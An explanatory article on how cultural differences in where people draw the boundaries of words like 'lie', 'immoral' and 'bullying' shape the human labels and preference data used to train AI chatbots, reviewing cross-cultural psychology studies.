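# Cultural variation in category boundaries and human preference data

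## Preference data and category boundaries

Preference data are records of what people think of an AI model's output. Companies that build chatbots show people a model's replies, ask which reply is better or whether a reply is unsafe, and use the answers in training. The people they pay or recruit to judge the replies are called raters, and one rater's recorded judgement of one item is called a label.

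Many of these judgements depend on how raters apply everyday words such as "lie", "bullying", "offensive" and "harmful". Each word names a category, and a person's category boundary separates the cases they would include from those they would leave out. People in different societies draw some of these boundaries in different places, so a set of labels depends partly on where its raters draw theirs.

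In a hypothetical case, a woman stays late to clean the shared kitchen at her office, and the next morning her manager asks who did it. She asks a chatbot what to answer. The chatbot advises her to say she has no idea, because modest people do not claim credit for small kindnesses. Two raters, Claire and Lin, review this reply on a form with a box marked "recommends lying". Claire ticks the box, but Lin leaves it empty.

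### What raters produce and how training uses it

The most familiar product of a rater's work is the preference pair. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes it as a prompt, two responses, and a note of which one the rater preferred. In the kitchen case, the alternative reply might advise the woman to say "it was me, no trouble". If a rater prefers that reply, the pair does not record why. Claire might choose it because the other one recommends lying, while somebody else might choose it because it is shorter.

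The usual way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A chatbot writes two replies to a prompt and a rater picks one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to score any reply. In the standard version, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes, the further one reply scores above the other, the higher the predicted chance that a rater prefers it. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, but the raters' choices still determine which kinds of replies become more likely.

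Good preference data are slow and expensive to collect, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so reward models have to generalise from a modest number of judgements. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, says that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements, for models that serve billions of people. Most of the replies a reward model scores are therefore ones no rater saw. If raters consistently marked down the kitchen advice and cases like it, the reward model would probably give low scores to similar advice about anonymous gifts or exam results.

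Safety labels are simpler. A rater records whether a text, an image or a conversation is safe, or how harmful it is on a scale. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examined eight such datasets, with tasks that ranged from spotting hate speech to judging conversations with chatbots. In one dataset each person judged only their own conversation with a chatbot, so each item had one rater, while in another an average of 742 people rated each of 66 items.

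Raters can also score a reply against a rubric, which is a list of requirements that a good reply should meet, such as "does not advise the user to deceive anyone". *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of feedback in fields where no program can check the answer. Often an AI judge does the scoring. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the judge marks each requirement pass or fail, and the reward is the share of requirements that the reply passes. A rubric at least makes the disputed word explicit, but Claire and Lin could still disagree about whether the kitchen advice meets the requirement on deception, with Claire failing it and Lin passing it.

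### Human labels in 2026

Developers now use AI models and written principles for much of the work that raters once did. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its alignment training (the part meant to shape a model's conduct) used ordinary RLHF data from chats, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026). The company has since added stories about AIs that behave admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, a written account of the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Claude also uses the constitution to write training data, including rankings of possible responses, as Anthropic explained when it published the current version in January 2026. These rankings serve the same purpose as raters' preference pairs. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it calls a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

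Researchers also mix human and machine labels. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) drew rubrics from one set of preferences labelled by people and another scored by OpenAI's GPT-4, and reports that the process settled after only 70 preference pairs. A handful of judgements can become the criteria for a very large number of replies, so it matters more whose judgements they are.

AI developers still use human labels. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it still uses workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the data used in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, as did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* in November 2025. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model's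 training data include material from users, human trainers and researchers. People also improve the rubrics that AI models write. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that these rubrics tracked human preferences more accurately when the model writing them had reference answers.

A written principle doesn't settle where a boundary lies either. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest in its constitution, but a person or, often, an AI model still has to judge whether the kitchen advice is dishonest. To test Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying to the user. The reviewer flags some cases and passes others, so in practice it has a boundary for "lying" too, which it presumably learned from human writing and earlier labels.

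### What a category boundary is

A few categories, such as prime numbers, have sharp boundaries, but there is no exact point at which words like "bald", "red" and "chair" start to apply.

Psychologists usually begin with a category's typical members. To most English speakers, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, though both are clearly birds. A typical lie might be a seller's claim that a car has never crashed when he knows it has. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes borderline cases as uncertain or doubtful cases that give rise to competing verdicts. The kitchen advice looks like a borderline case of lying because the woman would tell her manager something she knows is false, but she would gain nothing and harm nobody.

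McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave thirty college students 540 pairs of words, each naming an item and a category, and asked them in two separate sessions whether the item belonged to the category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about these items between sessions.

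Results like these led many researchers to treat category membership as graded, with a value of 1 for clear members, 0 for clear non-members, and something in between for borderline cases. Researchers disagree about how membership relates to typicality. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that the two must rest on different mental processes, because robins and penguins are equally birds but differ in typicality. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replies that both can depend on how closely a case resembles the category's prototype, or central example, just as a teacher can use the same marks to rank students and to decide who passes. As resemblance increases, typicality keeps rising, while membership stays at 0 at first, rises through the borderline region, and levels off at 1. Hampton checked this against judgements of 482 items in 17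 categories, and the predicted curve fitted them well.

A yes-or-no box on a rater's form works like the teacher's pass mark. The rater has to turn a degree of resemblance into a tick or a blank, so the form doesn't record how far the case was from the line. If Claire and Lin give the kitchen advice opposite labels, those labels don't show whether both found it borderline and differed only slightly, or whether they disagreed widely.

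Suppose that 60% of people say chess is a sport. Hampton warns against taking this as proof that everyone considers chess a sport to degree 0.6. Each person might be unsure and answer yes six times in ten, or 60% might firmly believe that chess is a sport while the rest firmly believe it is not. Asking the same people again can help distinguish these cases, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's second session pointed to a mixture. Students did change their minds, mostly about borderline items, but they differed from one another more than from their own earlier answers, so some of the disagreement was stable. Stable disagreement is a problem for RLHF as companies usually practise it, which, as Gârbacea objects, averages preferences and treats disagreement as noise.

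### Why Claire and Lin disagree

If a company asks the two raters again a month later and both give the same answers as before, simple doubt is an unlikely explanation, but several others remain.

Lin may think that a modest denial is not a lie. In that case she and Claire have a boundary difference, meaning that they put different cases under the same category name. Whole groups can also differ in this way. In *Chinese and Canadian Adults' Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001) found that Canadian adults counted a false statement as a lie when someone made it to hide their own good deed, while Chinese adults did not.

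Alternatively, Lin may agree that the woman would be lying but think it a decent thing to do. She leaves the box empty because she takes the form to be a list of faults and doesn't consider this lie a fault. This is an evaluation difference, in which people agree on what a case is but disagree on how good or bad it is. Ma et al. (2026) write in *When honesty meets modesty* that cultures that prize self-effacement tend to view modesty-related lies more favorably. The paper defines these lies as cases in which people understate their accomplishments relative to their peers. "Lies" is the researchers' word, and someone who draws the boundary where Fu's Chinese participants drew it might well approve of the understatement but not call it a lie.

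Or modesty may have nothing to do with it. Claire may tick boxes as freely on replies about kitchen knives, wine and tax returns as she does on this one. Strictness is a tendency to label all items more harshly. Saakyan and colleagues allow for it in their simplest statistical model, which predicts a rating from an overall average, an adjustment for the item and an adjustment for the rater that is the same for every item. Rating scales also introduce habits that researchers call response styles, such as preferring the extremes or the midpoint.

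The table shows the pattern each explanation would produce on its own if the company asked more questions and showed the two raters more replies.

| Explanation | "Would the woman be lying?" | "How bad is the advice?" | Labels on unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary difference | Claire says yes, Lin says no | They may or may not agree | Much the same |
| Evaluation difference | Both say yes | Claire thinks it worse than Lin does | Much the same |
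| Strictness | Claire is readier to say yes | Claire gives the harsher score | Claire is harsher throughout |

Raters often differ in a mix of strictness, category boundaries and evaluation. A single label cannot separate these differences, but labels on many items can help. If one group is harsher than another by a steady amount, strictness is the likely cause. A gap that changes size or direction from item to item, known as a group-by-item interaction, suggests a boundary difference. However, a difference in evaluation can produce the same pattern if raters don't classify each case separately from rating how bad it is.

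Severity is harder to separate from category membership for some words than for others. Hampton uses "bully" as an example of a category with no upper limit, because a person becomes a more typical bully the more aggressive and hateful they are. A rater who finds a shove more aggressive will therefore also be quicker to call it bullying. "Lie" is easier, because people can call something a lie and still approve of it.

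Each explanation calls for a different remedy. An analyst can correct for strictness by subtracting each rater's average harshness, but this won't remove a difference in where Lin and Claire draw the boundary. With an evaluation difference, the company has to decide whose view of modest lies its chatbot should follow. With a boundary difference, the two raters have in effect answered different questions, and pooling (combining many raters' labels into one, for instance by majority vote) treats their answers as if the question had been the same.

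People in different societies may draw category boundaries in different places. Whom a company should recruit as raters, and what it should ask them, depends partly on how often this happens, how much of the difference remains once their judgements are recorded as labels, and how pooling and training then change it.

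## Which acts are called immoral, a lie or bullying in different countries

People who name things differently can still see them in much the same way. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt and colleagues (1999) showed speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish pictures of 60 everyday containers, such as bottles, jars and boxes, and asked them to name the objects and to sort the pictures into piles of similar ones. Speakers of all three languages made similar piles but grouped the objects differently by name. The Chinese word *ping* covered 40 of the 60 objects, whereas the most common English name, "jar", covered 19. The sorting shows that Chinese speakers do not notice fewer differences between containers than English speakers do, though someone who saw only the names might think so.

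Unlike "jar", the word "immoral" expresses disapproval, so people in two countries who apply it differently may also disagree about how to behave. Their use of the word alone doesn't show whether they do. The most useful studies ask people in several countries about the same acts, with separate questions about whether the word fits and what they think of the act.

### "Immoral"

*Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) reports three studies of which acts people call immoral. In the first, about 600 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed a sentence by listing things that a "really immoral" person does. The researchers sorted the 1,259 answers into 46 kinds of behaviour. Stealing was the most common answer in Vancouver and Melbourne, while littering and spitting on the street were the most common in Shanghai. Killing was in the top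 ten in both Vancouver and Melbourne, but hardly any Chinese students mentioned it.

Students in Vancouver and Melbourne gave almost the same answers. How often they mentioned each kind of behaviour correlated at .89 between the two cities, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Between Vancouver and Shanghai the correlation was .07. Answers from Beijing and Shanghai were less alike than those from the two Western cities, with a correlation of .46. Students in Beijing wrote more about neglecting one's parents and betraying other people, and spitting was not in their top ten.

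Lists like these record what comes to mind first. A student who lists littering might still consider killing immoral, so in the second study everyone judged the same 26 behaviours, chosen because students in at least one city had often mentioned them. The 480 new participants were students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Beijing. They rated each behaviour as "Immoral", "Wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "Not wrong at all". The Canadians and Australians did not differ significantly on any behaviour, so Buchtel and colleagues combined them into one Western group.

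The table gives the percentage in each group who chose "Immoral" for nine of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting on a public street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Having casual sex with many people | 17% | 76% | 64% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |
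| Stealing someone's belongings | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Corruption and bribery | 84% | 87% | 66% |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Taking advantage of someone to better oneself | 68% | 67% | 63% |

The 58% of Beijing students who did not call killing immoral all chose "Wrong, but immoral isn't the best word". Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may think of killing as a matter for the law, too extreme for a word about morals. Few Westerners called spitting immoral, but their most common answer was that it is wrong. Much of the gap on both acts therefore reflects a difference in what people count as "immoral", since many who withheld the word still condemned the act.

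Unlike with spitting, the groups disagreed about whether casual sex was wrong, as well as whether to call it immoral. The most common Western answer was "Not wrong at all", while most students in Beijing and Hong Kong called it immoral. Without the third answer, the two disagreements would have looked the same.

A difference in overall strictness cannot explain the results either. Averaged over all 26 behaviours, 56% of the Beijing students and 47% of the Westerners chose "Immoral", so the Beijing group used the word more freely. Subtracting about ten points from every Beijing figure to correct for this would shrink the gap on spitting from about 60 points to 50, but widen the gap on killing from about 40 points to almost 50. No single correction can remove both gaps, because the difference between the groups varies by behaviour (a group-by-item interaction).

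The size of the gaps depends partly on how the researchers chose the behaviours. They included an act if it was a typical immoral act in any one city, which favours acts that people in other cities would not think of. Western and Beijing students differed by an average of 26 percentage points per behaviour, and the gap would probably be smaller for a random sample of misdeeds. The two groups were within five points on adultery and on taking advantage of others.

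Hong Kong fell between the other two groups, about 15 points from Beijing and 14 from the Western group on the average behaviour. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to the city's mixed Chinese and Western heritage. However, Hong Kong students were more likely than either of the other groups to call casual sex and adultery immoral.

In the third study, 128 Americans and 315 people from mainland China sorted the same 26 behaviours and also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each one was. About half of the Chinese participants were Beijing students and the rest were older people recruited online, but the two groups differed significantly on only two behaviours. The results followed the earlier pattern. Only 7% of the Americans called spitting immoral, compared with 70% of the Chinese participants, while 90% of the Americans and 52% of the Chinese participants called killing immoral.

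The more harmful the American participants rated a behaviour on average, the more of them called it immoral, with a correlation of .92. The correlation with incivility was lower, at .75. Among the Chinese participants, the correlation was .83 with incivility but only .27 with harm, which is too weak to distinguish from zero across 26 behaviours.

Chinese and American participants largely agreed on which acts were harmful, with a correlation of .80 between the two countries' average ratings. Their different use of "immoral" therefore does not show that the Chinese participants cared less about harm or saw less of it. Malt and colleagues found a similar pattern with containers, which people saw similarly but named differently. Both groups rated the acts they called immoral as more harmful than those they called merely wrong, but the difference was about a third of a point on a six-point scale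 for Chinese participants and more than one and a half points for Americans.

The two countries hardly agreed on which acts were uncivilised, with a correlation of .14 between their average incivility ratings. "Uncivilised" therefore also seems to have a different boundary in each country, and the strong Chinese link between "immoral" and "uncivilised" might arise simply because the two Chinese words are close in meaning.

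### Is it only a translation problem?

The Chinese students saw *bu daode*, the usual translation of "immoral", instead of the English word. A critic could say that the studies compared two different words and so provide no evidence about where people set the boundaries of a single category.

Buchtel and colleagues tested whether *bu daode* is a good translation of "immoral". They asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong to translate the English word, and 15 wrote *bu daode*. Another 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all of them picked *bu daode*. Dictionaries and official documents use the same translation. The results from Hong Kong are better evidence, because students there answered in Chinese and read the same term as the students in Beijing. In Hong Kong, 75% applied it to killing, compared with 42% in Beijing, so the choice of word cannot explain that difference.

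It could still account for much of the gap between Beijing and the West. In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) asked roughly 350 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list at least five examples of bad behaviour. Some listed immoral acts and others listed uncultured ones (*bu wenming* in Chinese).

The American lists of immoral and uncultured acts shared only stealing in their top ten. The immoral acts included killing, which 82% of participants mentioned, as well as stealing, cheating and rape. The uncultured acts included swearing, farting and picking one's nose. The two Chinese lists shared seven of their top ten, and being loud in public, littering and spitting were the top three on both. Only one of the 57 Chinese participants who listed *bu daode* acts mentioned killing. The Lithuanian lists shared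 three of their top ten, which puts Lithuania closer to the United States than to China.

Dranseika and colleagues conclude that *bu daode* does not translate "immoral". English speakers distinguish what is immoral from what is merely bad manners, but the Chinese pair of words doesn't mark that distinction.

If *bu daode* is the wrong translation of "immoral", another word might be right, so the researchers tested two candidates with new groups of participants. The first was *bu lunli*, which scholars often translate as "unethical". Participants gave examples such as insults, fighting, adultery and failing in one's duty to one's parents, and the list shared only stealing and adultery with the American top ten for "immoral". The second was *bu hefa*, which means "unlawful". Its list shared four acts with the American one, including killing and rape, so it was a closer match on the most serious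 acts. But participants also listed traffic violations and drunk driving, and an act can be immoral without being illegal. Dranseika and colleagues reject both candidates.

People making free lists may leave out acts they would include if asked. Differences between the lists may also reflect vocabulary rather than moral outlook. On the second point, Dranseika and colleagues cite separate research in which they described misdeeds to people without using "immoral" or *bu daode*. Chinese participants still treated breaches of convention as moral matters more often than Americans did. This suggests the difference goes beyond vocabulary, but it doesn't show how much of the gap over spitting or killing would remain without those words.

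The translation objection is therefore partly right. A student who does not call a killing *bu daode* has not denied that it is immoral in the English sense, which is a good reason not to claim that people in Beijing think spitting is worse than murder. The objection is less helpful to a company writing a form for raters in both languages. To ask Chinese raters which acts are "immoral", the company must choose a Chinese word, and each of the three that researchers have tried covers a different set of acts from the English word.

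### When a modest denial counts as a lie

The boundary of "lie" also seems to vary between countries, since Canadian adults, unlike Chinese adults, counted denying one's own good deed as a lie. But Fu and colleagues found that the two groups also evaluated these acts differently. The Chinese participants rated the denial positively and telling the truth about the good deed negatively. By the Chinese participants' standard, the chatbot in the kitchen case gave the woman good advice.

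Studies of children separate the two differences. In *Taiwan and Mainland Chinese and Canadian children's categorization and evaluation*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2001) told children aged 7, 9 and 11 stories in which a child does something good or bad and then lies or tells the truth about it. Fu and Lee, who worked on both that study and the adult one, later reviewed nearly thirty years of such research in *Psychological and behavioral stability in a rapid changing society* (2024). They report that the children in all three places agreed about which statements were lies.

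The children agreed on which statements were lies but disagreed about whether the modest lies were good or bad. At 7, children in Taiwan, mainland China and Canada all disapproved of them. By 11, the Chinese and Taiwanese children rated them quite positively, while Canadian children disapproved at every age. Fu and Lee conclude that different concepts of lying do not explain why Chinese people approve of modest lies.

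That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2001 study, in which adults did classify the denials differently. Perhaps people who have approved of a kind of statement for many years gradually stop calling it a lie, since "lie" usually sounds like an accusation. Testing this would require asking the same people at different ages, or at least giving the same stories to children and adults in both countries.

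A more recent study also suggests that many Chinese people see modest understatement as untruthful. Ma et al. told 97 children and 49 college students in China about two people who had each got two out of four answers right on a test, while all their classmates had got none. One reported the score truthfully, and the other claimed to have got every answer wrong. Asked which of the two had not told the truth, 84% of participants picked the one who had understated the score, as did 73% of a second sample of 125 people.

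These percentages are less decisive than they look. Participants had to choose one of the two people, so anyone who thought neither had really lied could not say so. They may have picked the understater simply because only that person said anything false. The story was also about test scores, and people might judge the denial of a kindness differently. Because all the participants were Chinese, the study cannot show whether Canadians or Americans would have answered differently.

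It shows that people can recognise an untruth and still not hold it against the speaker. In another story from the same study, both people had done worse than their classmates and one of them falsely claimed a perfect score. 88% of the college students said the truthful person deserved more praise, compared with only 51% when the lie was told out of modesty. In the second sample, 63% favoured the truthful person over the modest liar, which was not reliably different from an even split. Ma et al. also describe earlier work in which older Chinese children knew that characters who denied their good deeds were lying, but still saw them as modest and morally good.

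Fu and Lee compare studies published between 1997 and 2016, a period of rapid economic growth in China, and find that Chinese children continued to rate modest lies more favourably than immodest truths. Japanese children aged 7 to 11 also approved of modest lies.

Approval of lies told out of modesty varies with where children grow up. Children of Chinese descent born in Canada answered much like white Canadian children, while those who had moved there in adolescence answered much like children in China. A rater's ancestry could therefore be a poor guide to their view of such lies.

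Judgments of lying also vary with the situation. *Children's moral evaluations of lie-telling and truth-telling in modesty contexts* reports that American children at an elementary school in South Texas also tended to rate modest lies above immodest truths when the story involved people working together. Culture may therefore explain only part of the variation.

These studies give stronger evidence that cultures differ in how they judge lies than in what they count as a lie. Researchers have repeatedly found greater approval of lies told out of modesty among children and adults in several parts of East Asia. The evidence that Chinese people count different statements as lies comes mainly from one study of adults, and studies of children point the other way. If Lin leaves the "recommends lying" box empty, she is at least as likely to think the woman would be telling a decent lie as to think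 it would not be a lie.

### Words for bullying

"Bullying" raises the translation problem again, because many languages have several words that overlap with it. In *Definitions of Bullying*, Smith, Cowie and colleagues (2002) used 25 stick-figure cartoons to avoid relying on verbal definitions. The cartoons showed situations between schoolchildren, from friendly ones to fights, insults and exclusion from a group. Pupils in 14 countries, about 600 aged 8 and about 640 aged 14, decided whether particular words from their own language applied to each cartoon.

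The younger children mostly separated aggressive scenes from harmless ones. The 14-year-olds also distinguished ordinary fights from physical bullying, and treated verbal bullying and social exclusion as separate kinds of behaviour. Boys and girls differed less than the two age groups did.

The researchers then used the older pupils' answers to work out which scenes each of 67 words covered. Some words covered every kind of bullying. Others covered both physical and verbal attacks, only verbal attacks, or only physical aggression, and some referred mainly to leaving a person out.

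Suppose everyone in a class group chat except one boy moves to a new chat without telling him. Nobody has insulted or hit him. If the rating form in one country uses a word for bullying of every kind, a rater there may well tick the box. If the form in a second country uses a word that covers only physical and verbal attacks, a rater who finds the episode just as cruel has good reason to leave the box blank. A company that compared the two sets of labels could easily conclude that people in the second country don't mind exclusion, when their form asked only about physical and verbal attacks.

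Researchers have looked for a Chinese word closer to "immoral" than *bu daode* and not found one, but a language may have several words for bullying, and a translator can use the cartoons to check which one covers the intended cases. Smith and colleagues' results come from schoolchildren, however, and the change between the ages of 8 and 14 shows that the boundary can shift as people grow up. An adult rater may therefore not use these words as a 14-year-old in the same country does.

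### What the label "immoral" reveals about a rater

A company that wants to know what raters in Beijing and Vancouver value might give them a form listing the 26 behaviours, each with a single box marked "immoral". Its only data would be which boxes the raters ticked and which they left blank.

A tick for "immoral" shows that the rater disapproves of the act, since the word is a condemnation in both languages, and that the act fits the rater's understanding of the word. It doesn't show how bad the rater thinks the act is. An American's tick suggests that the rater sees the act as quite harmful, because the acts Americans call immoral are mostly the ones they rate as harmful. A Chinese rater's tick is much weaker evidence of that.

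A blank is far harder to interpret. In the second study by Buchtel and colleagues, 58% of the Beijing students did not call killing immoral, and 83% of the Westerners did not call casual sex immoral. On a form with only an "immoral" box, both groups might leave it blank. Yet all of those Beijing students condemned killing, while the most common Western view of casual sex was that nothing is wrong with it.

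The Beijing students might not leave the box empty. Participants were told that the study was about how people use the word "immoral", and they could answer that an act was wrong in some other way. On a form with only one box, some of the 58% might tick it for killing because they would have no other way to record that killing is wrong. The Beijing percentages therefore can't be used to predict what raters there would do on a different form, even with the same word and the same acts.

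A rater's city also doesn't determine which acts that person calls immoral. Students in Beijing split 42% to 58% over whether to call killing "immoral". Someone who knew only that a rater was a student in Beijing could predict with some confidence that the rater would condemn killing, but could do little better than guess whether the rater would use that word.

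## What people weigh when they classify an act

Western students may have called spitting wrong but not immoral because it breaks a rule without directly hurting anyone. When people classify an act, they can consider whether it hurts someone and whether the person meant to do it, and they often care how the people involved are related. If two societies weigh these things differently, they may put the same act in different categories.

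### Morality and convention

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether young children treat all rules alike. He and his colleagues described a child hitting another child, or a child wearing pyjamas to school, and asked whether the act was wrong. They then asked whether it would still be wrong at another school, or if the principal said there was no rule against it. Turiel classed a judgement as moral if the child thought the act wrong regardless of place or authority, and as conventional if the child thought a different rule would make it acceptable.

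By age four, most children answered differently about moral violations and breaches of convention, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. They usually said that hitting was wrong because it hurt somebody, but they objected to breaches of convention because adults had forbidden or might punish them. Turiel defined morality as a matter of harm, justice and rights, and he expected people in every culture to distinguish it from convention in this way.

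Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged this in 1987 with a study of orthodox Hindus in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar and of Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups thought it immoral to kick a sleeping dog. The Indian participants also condemned a widow who eats fish two or three times a week, and an eldest son who gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. When Shweder's team asked questions similar to Turiel's, the Indian participants treated both acts as moral wrongs and hardly anything as mere convention.

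Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish arouses sexual desire, so a widow who ate it might have sex and offend her dead husband's spirit. They also believed that a son who ate chicken so soon after his father's death would deny his father's soul salvation. Someone with these beliefs could condemn both acts because somebody suffers, which is the same reason a Chicagoan condemns kicking a dog.

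If Turiel is right, a clear definition will not always make raters agree. Suppose a chatbot recommends fish to a widow as a good source of protein, and the rating form defines "harmful" as "likely to make someone suffer". A rater who shares the beliefs Shweder recorded could label the advice harmful, while a rater in Chicago could label it harmless. Both would be applying the definition correctly.

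### Offensive acts that hurt nobody

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to get around this problem by asking about acts that offend people but have no obvious victim. They interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, the relatively wealthy Porto Alegre and the poorer Recife. Half of the adults in each city were university students, and the other half were of lower social class.

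The adults heard five main stories. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. The others were about a son who breaks a promise to visit his mother's grave, a brother and sister who secretly kiss on the mouth, and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. After each story the interviewer asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. The interviewer also described one country where the act is common and another where people never do it, and asked whether either country had a bad custom.

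The table gives the average percentage of the five stories to which each group of adults gave each answer.

| Adults | Someone is harmed | It would bother me | Stop or punish it | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 40% | 61% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 41% | 50% | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 51% | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35% | 44% | 34% | 29% |
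| Philadelphia, lower class | 34% | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, students | 28% | 65% | 19% | 14% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm, so perceived harm cannot easily explain why lower-class adults condemned so much more than students did. Haidt and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which a participant had said the act was offensive but hurt nobody. In 60% to 79% of these cases, lower-class adults still said the act would be wrong in any country, compared with 10% to 33% for students.

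People could also be offended by an act without calling it wrong. The Philadelphia students said 65% of the acts would bother them, a higher share than in either Brazilian city, but they said only 14% would be wrong regardless of the country. They seem to have considered their own disgust a poor reason to condemn someone else.

The study has weaknesses. In Philadelphia all the students were White and all the lower-class adults were Black, so class there can't be separated from race, although the class gap was also large in Porto Alegre, where everyone was White. Turiel's colleagues object to the question about punishment, because people punish breaches of convention too. The question about other countries is also imperfect, because some people may be reluctant to criticise foreigners even for acts they consider plainly wrong. When the Recife students heard about a girl who pushes a boy off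 a swing and hurts him, 80% wanted someone to stop or punish her, but only 50% said that a country where people often do this has a bad custom.

People everywhere may judge distant wrongs more gently. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports evidence that adults condemn an act less severely when it happened elsewhere or long ago, or when local authorities approve of it. Turiel's test counts a judgement as moral only if these factors don't change it.

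Renatas Berniūnas, who also worked on the study of *bu daode*, has since led two studies with questions closer to Turiel's. Participants judged acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple, and said whether each harmed anyone. They treated many of the acts as moral wrongs even though they had called them harmless.

Defenders of harm-based accounts doubt that such answers can be taken at face value. Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that people recognise an immoral act by perceiving someone who does damage and someone who suffers it. *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (Gray, Schein and Ward, 2014) reports five studies in which people intuitively linked supposedly victimless wrongs with victims and suffering. A person who tells an interviewer that nobody was hurt may therefore still feel that there was a victim. When Haidt interviewed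 adults about the flag story, 12% named a victim other than the woman herself, usually "the country".

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as harm. If a country or a soul can be a victim, and a vague sense of damage is enough, people may see harm in almost everything they condemn, but then "harm" itself has different boundaries for different people. If harm requires a victim whom the participant can name, the studies by Haidt and Berniūnas show that many people condemn harmless acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as unsettled and calls for more careful research.

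Shweder later argued that harm and rights belong to only one of three moral codes, which he called the ethics of autonomy. The ethics of community concerns duty and respect within a group, and the ethics of divinity concerns purity and the soul. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, review studies from five countries and conclude that Western participants argue mainly from autonomy, while Eastern participants argue from both autonomy and community. A rater who thinks in terms of community has reasons to call an act immoral even when they see no victim.

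### Whether the person meant it

People who agree that somebody was hurt may still disagree about how much it matters that the harm was an accident. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

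Each participant heard four stories, in which a character hit someone, took someone else's bag, poisoned a village well or ate forbidden food. The researchers varied whether the character acted deliberately or by accident, or whether he had a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants then rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward it deserved, and how it would affect the character's reputation.

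Across all the societies, people had about five times the odds of rating an act one point more harshly if it was deliberate or motivated. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft but by only 1.5 for eating forbidden food. It mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and made no significant difference overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba, who herd livestock in Namibia.

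Yasawans still consider the reasons for an act. In a second set of stories, they and people in virtually every other society judged a man who hit someone much less harshly if he was defending himself or needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. No society excused a man who sincerely believed that hitting a weak person would toughen that person up.

McNamara, Willard and colleagues, in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, looked more closely at Yasawa, where custom discourages speculating about what others are thinking. They compared accidents, in which someone causes damage unintentionally, with failed attempts, in which someone intends damage but causes none. The participants were 151 Yasawans, 219 Fijians of Indian descent and 561 people from Canada and the United States.

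On a five-point scale, Yasawans rated accidents 0.20 points worse than failed attempts. Indo-Fijians rated failed attempts worse by 0.85 points, and North Americans did so by 0.50. Each figure compares two ratings from the same group, so a general tendency to score harshly can't explain the reversal in Yasawa. Indo-Fijians also place great weight on family and community, so a broad contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures doesn't explain it either.

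A disagreement about facts may explain part of it, as Turiel suggested for fish and chicken. Participants also rated how deliberate each act was. Yasawans placed the accidents about halfway between "on purpose" and "by accident", while the other groups rated them as more accidental. McNamara and colleagues mention that people with such customs may doubt that accidents are ever entirely accidental. Some Yasawans may therefore have blamed the person for something they suspected he partly meant to do.

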